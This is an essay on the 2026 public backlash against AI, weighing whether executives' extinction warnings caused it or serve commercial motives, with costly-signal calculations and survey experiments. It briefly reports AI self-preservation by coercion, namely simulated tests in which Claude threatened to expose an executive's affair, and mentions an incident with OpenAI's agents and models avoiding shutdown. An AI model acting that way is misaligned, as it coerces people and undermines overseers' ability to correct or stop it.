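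In *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, Wright (2026) argued that writers are not morally responsible for crimes they never encouraged, but that people may fairly ask whether some kinds of speech make crimes more likely. Krishnan had called the attack the "logical outcome" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Wright saw no reason to think Yudkowsky's arguments contributed more to the attack than the impression that rich and powerful people were keeping those arguments from getting a fair hearing in politics. Nobody has shown how much either influenced the accused man.

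### Executives who blame other executives

In March 2026 David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, said that the heads of AI companies were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". His complaint covered much more than the risk of extinction. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* lists the remarks he had in mind, including Dario Amodei's forecast of white-collar job losses and his statement that Claude might be conscious. Alex Karp of Palantir, a software company that works with the military, had said that AI would reduce the economic and political power of highly educated voters, many of them women and Democrats.

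Jensen Huang of Nvidia similarly complained on the *No Priors* podcast that "very well respected people" had done a lot of damage with an end-of-the-world story. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang critiques well respected people*, he worried that a message that was 90% doom scared people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. He also conceded that the pessimists say many sensible things. Elsewhere he has argued that Americans trust AI less than Chinese people do, and that this is helping China innovate faster.

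Some of the industry's critics agree that executives helped create the fear. Casey Newton wrote in *Sam Altman's second thoughts* (Platformer) that the people building AI had "co-created" the public's disdain for it, and he traced Altman's warnings back to 2015. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Malik (2026) described a "self-inflicted messaging crisis" in *Eat Your Words*. But Newton considers the warnings honest and wants the public to have more control over AI companies, whereas Sacks and Huang want executives to stop frightening people.

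In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned after four months as a researcher at Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His warning drew 142 million views on X, and members of both parties in Congress called for action, according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*. Amodei and others had been saying similar things for years with less effect, which Axios attributes to Coxon's tone and timing. Until then, much of the backlash against AI had been about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. Executives' forecasts of unemployment may have contributed to that backlash, but their talk of extinction probably contributed much less.

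The comparison with China is weak evidence against the warnings. The Stanford report behind it found more trust in AI across developing countries generally, so faster economic growth or better experiences with earlier technologies could explain the gap. Chinese media also report American executives' warnings about AI. If the warnings are accurate, a company that stopped giving them would calm people by leaving them less informed.

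### Better explanations

Lehane also blamed the industry, saying that companies "need to do a much better job" of telling people why AI will be good for them and their families. In January, he had published an "AI populist" agenda that described AI as "a basic right", according to Transformer's *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight*. In April, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and that OpenAI's "positive message will win over time". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replied that the company's leaders should stop caricaturing Anthropic.

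In August, Mark Zuckerberg wrote a 6,500-word essay on AI's possibilities. He found it surprising that "the discourse from many developing AI is so filled with doom", and promised that everyone could share in the coming abundance (Wilkins, 2026, *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*).

These executives have a point about what people know. Axios contrasts a typical manager, who uses AI to look things up and improve emails, with an Anthropic employee who watches unreleased models improve every day. The manager can't be expected to know what AI might do for medicine. Stanford's *AI Index* found that experts and the American public see AI's potential differently. Experts' greater knowledge may explain part of that gap, but they also have more to gain from AI than most people do.

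Lehane said he understood people's worries about jobs, bills and harm to children, but likened them to worries about earlier technologies, according to TechRadar's *This is not fun and games…*. A family whose electricity bill has risen because of a data centre is right about the harm, and explaining AI's benefits does little to address it. Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, said in the institute's *Tech backlash reaches fever pitch* that treating the backlash as a public relations problem would be "tremendously misguided".

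In a white paper published in the spring, OpenAI suggests stronger safety nets, which governments could fund with higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income. The proposal does address who would pay for the disruption, but it costs the company nothing until a legislature passes the taxes.

Audiences can also react badly to optimistic messages. When Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, heralded AI's arrival in a speech to graduating students, they booed him loudly. Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, says there have been several such incidents. Several AI executives privately told Axios that they would not know how to sound more uplifting until AI did more than write code or threaten people's jobs.

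### A crisis of trust

In a statement that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog on 16 August, Amodei agreed that the public's negative view of AI is a big problem. He did not think that warnings from him or other AI leaders were the main cause, and he rejected the proposed cure. He called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that goes back decades. In his view, ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of always "cooking up some new way to screw them over", and AI is only the latest example.

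He therefore saw no use in the "glitzy marketing campaign" that some people had urged on Anthropic. He thought most people find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. But a month later, he opened *We Must Pace the Frontier* with the diseases that science might cure.

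Distrust would explain why people dislike both optimistic messages and warnings from AI companies. A suspicious listener hears a company's praise for its product as advertising, and asks why the company is still building something it warns about. Distrust would also fit Huang's comparison with China, if people there have more faith in their institutions.

But the explanation is convenient for Amodei, whose warnings are among the most prominent. Decades of general distrust cannot by themselves explain why people turned against AI in particular, or why they did so recently. Wilkins writes that only a few years ago Americans were excited about new technology. Distrust and the warnings can also work together, because someone who already distrusts a company has another reason for fear when its chief executive says its product may be dangerous. Amodei's account allows for this, since he denied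 only that the warnings were the main cause.

Wilkins accuses AI executives of treating public anger as a "trust" problem that a little showmanship can fix. This criticism applies more to Zuckerberg's essay than to Amodei's statement. Still, a cure for cancer would not settle who should pay for the power grid or what happens to people who lose their jobs.

### Fear as a reasonable response

Jason Wolfe of OpenAI publicly disagreed with Lehane, saying that the fear is reasonable and that companies must answer it through their conduct. Altman had taken a partly similar view on the day of the attack, when he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and that the democratic process must remain more powerful than companies. In the same post he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Newton replied that this was unconvincing from someone who had warned of AI's dangers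 for a decade and whose company had fought attempts to regulate it.

People inside the companies share some of the public's fears. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has absorbed how much is at stake. When Coxon resigned, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support. These researchers know the technology unusually well, which makes the fears harder to dismiss as ignorance. But many people join safety teams because they are already worried, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from a random group of engineers.

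Calling the public's fear reasonable also leaves open which fears are right. In May 2026 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour on a very large scale. The same week Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level office jobs AI would have eliminated by then. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) gave evidence for both views. Meta had laid off nearly 8,000 people while planning to spend at least $125 billion, largely on AI. But Stanford researchers found unemployment since 2023 had risen mostly in the sectors least exposed to AI, and a former Microsoft executive said AI was becoming a convenient excuse for any layoff.

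A worker who blames AI for a colleague's dismissal may therefore be wrong about the cause. A clear explanation might correct that mistake, but better conduct by AI companies would not. Better conduct would help with problems the companies do cause, as long as outsiders could see the change.

### The reasons people give

Americans who tell pollsters they are pessimistic about AI generally cite everyday concerns such as automation at work and damage to human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Electricity bills and children's safety also come up often enough that Lehane has named them himself. Privacy is another worry. Newton's newsletter noted a survey in which most Europeans did not trust American or Chinese technology companies with their data. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that people see AI monitoring workers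 and protesters and conclude that a technological oligarchy wants to control them.

When AI executives talk about "loss of control", they usually mean that humanity might lose control of its machines. Newton, on the podcast *Hard Fork*, meant that ordinary people feel they never asked for AI and have "no meaningful control over it". West makes much the same point when she talks about people's sense of agency. A company could completely solve the technical problem of controlling AI without addressing this political complaint.

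The claim that doomers spread the fear doesn't explain most of these reasons, since groups such as PauseAI talk mainly about extinction. Blaming executives better explains fears about jobs, because executives have prominently forecast job losses. But people notice higher electricity bills without hearing about them from executives. Distrust may make all these worries worse, but bills, layoffs and surveillance give even people who started out trusting the industry grounds for complaint.

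Some members of the public do fear extinction. Newton cites a survey in which most voters thought superintelligence would be mostly harmful. The survey does not show why they thought so, or whether they would have thought of the subject unprompted.

### Who counts as a "doomer"?

Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) applies the word "doomer" to anyone who believes that AI poses an existential threat to society. That definition would cover several executives who signed the 2023 statement, including Altman, but people who blame doomers for the attack on his home do not seem to count him as one.

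Other writers use "doomer" more loosely. Tom's Guide's *People have painted a doomer narrative* took Huang to mean people who predict mass unemployment, and Axios wrote that layoffs had given the "doomer" camp new material. The *Fortune* headline on Lozano and Oyekanmi's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) called the accused "a 20-year-old AI doomer". RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) said that "the AI doomers" had begun attacking technology companies and cited the same man as the latest example.

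The word "doomer" thus covers a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, a critic who counts layoffs, and a man charged with attempted murder. This makes it easy to miss a bad argument: doomers attacked Altman's home, people who worry about layoffs are doomers, and so worrying about layoffs is dangerous. Few people would defend that argument if it were spelled out, but a speaker can imply it by calling both the accused man and people who worry about layoffs "doomers".

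The label "doomer" also describes a mood instead of a claim, so someone who applies it to a forecast of job losses does not have to say which number is wrong. TechRadar's reporter accepted the label ironically ("Call me a 'doomer'") and listed job cuts, energy prices and cases of psychosis linked to AI as reasonable grounds for distrust. Lubrano warned against grouping organizations that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force.

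The industry can fairly reply that the violence is real. The attack could have killed someone, and people on social media cheered it. Outside the industry, San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, also asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has found that a growing number of Americans tolerate violence against officials or corporations in support of their beliefs. This is a good reason to avoid language that makes killing an executive sound like self-defence, but a much weaker reason to avoid saying that AI is dangerous, which executives also say.

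Lubrano also thinks that dismissing peaceful critics can make violence more likely. He pointed to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 19th century. In his account, they objected to how employers introduced the machines and turned violent after nobody listened. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said her group's peaceful protests give people "something other than violence to do".

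## Do the warnings serve the companies that give them?

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, answered in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". Serazio pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public.

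Coxon meant that the people who build AI believe what they say about it, and Serazio meant that their companies may profit when they say it. Both can be right, but neither point settles whether AI is dangerous, because a warning can be sincere or profitable whether or not it is true.

### Four possible motives

Critics suspect that AI companies warn about AI's dangers to advertise their products, attract investors, draw attention away from immediate harms, and win rules that shut out rivals. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists all four as benefits that technology companies get from talk of existential risk.

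The simplest claim is that the warnings work as advertising. A company that calls its product dangerous is also telling customers that the product is powerful. If AI can wipe out civilisation, Serazio writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who thought OpenAI had no reason to worry about scaring off customers while it was selling "fearsome power". The writer Joseph Bernstein made a similar argument about the alarm over Facebook after the 2016 election. He argued that people who blamed Facebook's targeted messages for Donald Trump's victory were helping the company's sales pitch, because advertisers want to buy persuasion.

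The companies' advertisements don't fit this claim well. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In the ones he describes, AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter. If executives thought fear sold chatbots to ordinary people, they would presumably use it in their commercials.

Investors are a more plausible audience. They buy a share of future profits, so they may care more about how powerful AI could become than what it does today. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was promoting a "total addressable market" of $30 trillion, the revenue available if it won every possible customer. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of escaping AI agents and ruined civilisations win press coverage and impress investors.

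Some critics think the warnings mainly distract from harms AI already causes. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She found the timing suspicious because the executives' September warnings came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* names wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real dangers. But the September warnings also came two months after the accident with OpenAI's agents, so the timing fits sincere concern equally well. Survey experiments have tested whether such warnings do distract people.

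The last motive is regulatory capture. Warnings that AI is terribly dangerous can support the argument that the government should trust only a few large companies with it. Sam Altman's 2023 request for licences raises suspicion of this motive, because a fee or an audit that OpenAI can easily afford might be too expensive for a start-up. *Views on AI aren't binary* adds a subtler version, in which companies appear responsible by calling for rules on extinction-level systems, while the "lesser" products they already sell escape regulation. Companies' statements about particular bills are better evidence of this motive than their essays.

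These motives conflict. Strict rules would slow the sales the advertising is supposed to produce, and a company that wanted to avoid attention would not ordinarily tell Congress that its product might kill everyone. A single warning could still impress an investor and distract a journalist. But a critic who alleges all four motives at once has a theory that almost any statement would confirm.

### Criti-hype

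Several critics used the word "criti-hype" in the autumn of 2026. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, coined it in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Horning explains in *The postman always rings twice* that Vinsel meant critics who take developers' extravagant claims at face value and so end up promoting the technology they attack.

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies the idea to emotion AI, software that is supposed to detect what people feel. Anyone who warns that governments will use it to manipulate whole populations accepts the seller's claim that it works. Rules written to prevent mass manipulation would miss more ordinary harms, such as those in hiring and criminal investigations. According to the paper, early drafts of the European Union's AI Act had this fault until campaigners drew attention to the harms emotion AI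 was actually causing.

The word has since changed its meaning. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses it for "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech", so the critics are now the people selling the technology. The introduction to a VICE podcast with Vinsel had already suggested that people who say a technology could ruin everything are "selling something". In 2023 the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff made a similar complaint about the executives who signed the extinction statement, writing that they were essentially saying "hold me back!" in an essay quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. The difference matters because a company that disguises a boast as a confession is deceiving people, whereas an outsider who repeats a false boast is only gullible.

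In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour accepts that Coxon and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic mean what they say about extinction, but he thinks they are confused. In his view, a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. He thinks researchers describe its regular behaviour as a "goal" because that helps them predict it, and then start to treat the goal as a real cause that could produce further goals, such as avoiding being switched off.

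Seymour may be right about what a goal is, but his argument is less reassuring than he suggests. The July accident did not depend on whether OpenAI's agents truly wanted anything, and a more capable group of agents could do more damage whether or not they had goals in his sense.

Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) extend the charge to optimists in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*. They call doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin" because both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. This fairly describes what most executives say, but a statement about AI's power is hype only if it exaggerates. Jones's claim that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement is too strong, given how much of Anthropic's programming AI already does. Full recursive self-improvement would need much more, but people who repeat the companies' claims about AI's power are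 not necessarily being fooled.

### Do warnings bring in money?

Investment in AI grew quickly while executives were warning of its dangers. Funding for generative AI nearly octupled between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that the warnings had caused this growth. They preferred the simpler explanation that ChatGPT both excited investors and alarmed people. They added that even if the warnings did attract money, companies could spend some of it on reducing immediate harms. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the best-known open letters about AI, so the paper is not from a neutral party, but its point about cause still holds.

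A company evidently does not need to frighten people to attract investors and profit from the AI boom. Nvidia's market value rose from about $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out, although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had never worried about the technology.

Lennard herself mentions that AI stocks fell during the September warnings. The investor hypothesis seems to predict the opposite, but the fall is only weak evidence against it. Many things move share prices in a given week, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded at the time. A call for a slowdown might well hurt chip makers while making the company that issued it look more valuable.

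Economists would normally use an event study to test whether warnings raise a company's value. They would collect many unexpected warnings, measure how AI companies' shares moved in the hours after each one, and subtract the overall market's movement. This is hard for private companies, whose valuations change only when they raise money, often months apart. To measure the effect on sales, researchers would compare customers who heard a warning with similar customers who did not. Without such results, the claim that warnings of doom benefit the companies financially rests on motive and plausibility.

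When Anthropic filed for its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public, on 26 October 2026, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put the list of risks at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counted 93 pages of risks out of 335. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had 38 pages of risks out of more than 250.

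The length of Anthropic's risk section is weak evidence of what its leaders believe. American law requires companies to tell investors what could go wrong, and shareholders can sue over a danger that a company left out, so lawyers have good reason to include everything. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that isn't generally seen as a threat to humanity, wrote 50,400 words about its own risks. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that Anthropic wrote little about risks to people other than investors. In one passage that Ortutay quotes, Anthropic warns that its models may develop too fast for adequate safety measures, and the consequences it lists include regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation.

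The founders' letter in the same filing is better evidence that the warnings have a commercial use. In it, they tell prospective shareholders that they started Anthropic largely "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". The danger is part of the case for buying the shares, because a company that protects people from a danger needs that danger to be serious. Quartz had made a similar point in January, when it described Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* as partly "a positioning statement".

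Warnings may also make a company's promises easier to believe. Amodei feared that a company's praise for its own technology would sound like propaganda. If it does, the company's warnings sound candid by comparison. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) identifies a similar move in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei distances himself from AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, then makes enormous predictions of his own. This may have led readers to trust his predictions more, even if he didn't intend that effect.

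### Four replies to the critics

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls all the stories about corporate motives "clearly false". He begins with researchers who have no AI company to promote, citing a survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 people, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to invent the methods behind modern AI, now spend much of their time warning about it, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to do so. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them and runs a $3 billion AI company, is not worried.

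This is good evidence that executives did not simply invent the fear. It is less independent than it looks, because Grace and colleagues did their survey in 2024, after a year of wide reporting on the extinction statement. Academics may also gain grants and prestige when people think their subject is important. The reply also doesn't address profit. A drug company can use the fact that cancer is deadly in its advertising, even though oncologists with nothing to sell agree that it is.

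Alexander also argues that several leaders were worried before they had companies. Altman and Elon Musk issued their warnings in 2014 and 2015, before they founded OpenAI. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he was discussing the danger from superintelligence with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) similarly notes that Musk gave $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial two years before critics accused him of raising the alarm for commercial reasons.

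Amodei's case is the strongest of these, since in 2013 he had nothing to sell. Altman's is weaker because he helped launch OpenAI within a year of his warning, and its founders cited the danger as a reason for starting it. Musk's $10 million was a lot of money for the researchers but a small part of his fortune. Even Amodei could have sincerely held the same belief for thirteen years and found in the tenth that it had become good for business.

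Private statements are more informative than public ones because they aren't made to impress the public. In 2017, Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired a lawyer named Page Hedley to advise on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed to executives that AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid a catastrophic race. He later told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's leaders, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" If Hedley's account is accurate, Amodei's side was losing an argument about money inside the company, which is hard to explain as marketing.

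Some employees have also risked their own money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed this could cost him about $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions as well. Both men gained a great deal of attention, and Kokotajlo started a non-profit that warns about AI, but few people would give up that much money to promote the company they were leaving. Their conduct is much stronger evidence of their own sincerity than of the sincerity of the executives, whom Coxon accused of acting irresponsibly.

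The remaining reply is that most of the largest technology companies play the danger down. If warnings of doom were good for the whole industry, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia would probably give them too, but their leaders have mostly said the opposite. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence showing up, although two of his colleagues had just signed the extinction statement. This is strong evidence against an industry-wide plot, but much weaker evidence against the claim that warnings help particular companies. Nvidia sells chips across the industry and would lose from a slowdown, whereas Anthropic has built its reputation on safety and gains when customers and governments think safety matters.

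### Cheap talk and costly signals

Warnings differ in how much they reveal about the speaker. Some are cheap talk, which anyone could say without losing anything. Others are costly signals, acts that would bring a large loss to a speaker who did not mean them. A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much this difference matters.

Suppose that before hearing a company leader speak, a listener thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the leader privately rates the risk from AI as high. A leader who does so will issue a public warning with probability 0.8. The listener must also ask how often an unworried leader would give the same warning. If talk is cheap and worry is good publicity, that probability might be 0.4. Bayes' rule, which tells people how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives

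P(worried | warns) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67.

If warning has serious drawbacks, so that an unworried leader would do it with a probability of only 0.05, the last term in the denominator shrinks to 0.025 and the answer rises to 0.94. The calculation may be easier to follow with 1,000 imagined leaders, half of them worried.

| | Cheap warning | Costly warning |
|---|---|---|
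| Worried leaders who warn, out of 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Unworried leaders who warn, out of 500 | 200 | 25 |
| Share of those warning who are worried | 400 of 600, or 0.67 | 400 of 425, or 0.94 |

Worried leaders warn equally often in both columns, and only the number of unworried leaders who also warn changes. Each of the four suspected motives gives an unworried leader a reason to warn, so each one, if real, makes a warning less informative. If unworried leaders warned as often as worried ones, a warning would be worthless as evidence of belief, and the listener should leave the probability that the leader is worried at 0.5. A warning would be evidence that the leader is unworried only if unworried leaders warned more often than worried ones, so the critics' argument doesn't support that conclusion without showing that they do.

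The cost might also silence some worried leaders. If only 200 of the 500 worried leaders spoke up, a warning would still raise the estimated probability that a leader was worried to 0.89 (200 of 225). But 300 of the 775 silent leaders would also be worried, so silence would be poor evidence that a leader was calm.

Executives risked little by signing a one-sentence statement in 2023, so their signatures are weak evidence of sincerity. Asking for rules that one's own company already meets may be even weaker evidence. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign a non-disparagement agreement was much stronger evidence. Amodei's warnings fall somewhere between, because they have annoyed the White House but also helped to distinguish Anthropic from its competitors. In November, Anthropic postponed training its next model by six weeks. An unworried company would have had less reason to do that, though six weeks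 is not very long.

All of these probabilities concern what a leader believes. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. His willingness to risk $2 million is good evidence that he means it, but not that the figure is correct.

### Sincerity and authority

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks that AI companies are in the wrong whether or not they believe their own warnings. In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious manufacturers exist. He argues that AI companies that believe their warnings should stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that those that don't are exploiting the anxiety of millions to enrich a few shareholders. He calls the practice "doom trolling".

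Newport leaves out the companies' own answer. They believe that someone will build dangerous AI anyway, and that the world is safer if careful people get there first. Ford could not say this about its trucks, because a rival's burning truck would not kill Ford's customers. The answer is consistent but very convenient. Seymour complains in Jacobin that "the risk is the justification," since every increase in the danger gives the company another reason to continue.

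Karpf thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, though he does not extend this trust to Altman or Musk. He still denies that AI companies should decide how fast AI develops. He argues that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. He also says Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way.

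Karpf's best example is the plan for embedded evaluators. Amodei modeled it on bank supervisors, who work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator invited by Anthropic has no such power. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn far less than the engineers they work beside, many will eventually apply to join them, and if the industry matches those salaries, it will be paying its own inspectors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

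Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had already called for binding law in June, and the law he proposed in November, after Karpf wrote, would meet the objection about enforcement. It would not remove the conflict of interest, because a rule that requires what Anthropic already does would burden its competitors more. But a company that sincerely thought its precautions were necessary would also want everyone else to adopt them, so the request alone doesn't show whether Anthropic is acting from conviction or self-interest.

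Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said in the group's *Statement* (2026) that people can't trust "these self-interested billionaires" but should believe their warnings that the technology is dangerous. She wanted Congress to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected, then pass strict rules that did not undermine open source models or entrench the largest companies.

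## How do alarming and reassuring messages change people's views?

Jensen Huang thinks talk of doom frightens people away from AI, and some critics think it distracts them from harms they ought to worry about more. Survey experiments can test both claims. In most of them, people's views shifted a little in the direction of the message. Where researchers measured both, people's views of AI itself changed more than their views on how strictly governments should regulate it.

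### Extinction headlines and immediate harms

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested what they call the "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants from the US, the second had 1,500 from the US and 1,500 from the UK, and the third had 4,800 from the US. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about existential risk, another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

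In the first study, people who had read about existential risk rated AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe 0.28 points higher than the control group did on a scale from 1 to 5, a shift of 7% of the range. The average would rise by that much if 28 in every 100 people moved up one point and the rest did not move. The shift was similar in the third study, at 0.25 points. On a scale from 1 to 10, also used in that study, it was 0.31 points, or 3% of the range, and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few of those would probably look significant by luck.

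If extinction headlines distracted people, readers would also have become less worried about immediate harms. The results on this point were mixed.

| What people rated about immediate harms | Study | Effect of extinction headlines | Share of the scale's range | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | +4.5% | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | +3.0% | 0.22 |
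| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | +1.6% | 0.56 |
| How serious they would be (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | −4.7% | 0.051 |
| How serious they would be (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | +1.2% | 0.67 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | +4.0% | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | +0.8% | 0.71 |

Only one of the seven estimates points towards distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level, and the third study, which was larger, did not reproduce it. In the only clearly significant result, people in the first study who read about extinction became slightly more worried about immediate harms as well. Participants in the third study thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

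This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another. But critics who complain of distraction often mean that talk of extinction could crowd wrongful arrests out of front pages and congressional hearings, where space and time are limited, even if no individual reader became less concerned about them. An experiment on individual readers cannot test that claim.

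### Eight pages of bad news

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people seven or eight pages to read, much more than five headlines. They mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it, so they wrote two versions of the same neutral articles. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". They did the same with articles about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products.

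A fifth group read a "Doomsday" packet, which the researchers included to check that reading could shift opinions at all. It contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and an Anthropic report on simulated tests in which Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair. Hou and colleagues analysed answers from 815 Americans who had passed a reading test, 97 of whom read this packet.

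The human-like wording made almost no difference. When results for the two technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. The Doomsday packet, however, lowered readers' opinion of AI's overall effect on society by 0.40 points on a five-point scale (10% of its range) and their confidence in safety testing by 0.32 points (8%).

Hou and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data would be if opinions had changed with how likely they would be if opinions had not. The factor was about 37 for safety testing and 147,324 for AI's effect on society. The second factor indicates very strong evidence that opinions changed, but it doesn't measure the size of the change, which was less than half a point.

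The researchers compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. For safety testing, they also asked different questions before and after, so subtracting one score from the other is unreliable. The other four groups provide a comparison, because they answered the same questions and the researchers had assigned people to groups at random. Those groups became slightly more positive about AI's effect on society, by 0.05 to 0.13 points, and more confident in testing, by 0.13 to 0.27. Relative to them, the Doomsday readers' scores fell by about half a point on both measures, so the packet's effect was probably somewhat larger than the before-and-after changes.

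The Doomsday articles may well have made people more afraid of losing control of AI, although Hou and colleagues found no clear change. Doomsday readers' agreement with statements about losing control fell by 0.14 points, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points in the other groups. The statements shown after reading were more extreme, which may have hidden the effect. Before reading, participants considered whether people might rely too much on AI, and afterwards whether people might become unable to turn it off.

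Even so, eight pages of alarming material shifted people's views by perhaps an eighth of the scale, not a lot more than five headlines did. The two studies asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that one frightening article is unlikely to turn an optimist into a pessimist.

### An evening at Harvard

A live argument might persuade people more than a text they are paid to read online. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes on why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys before and after the event.

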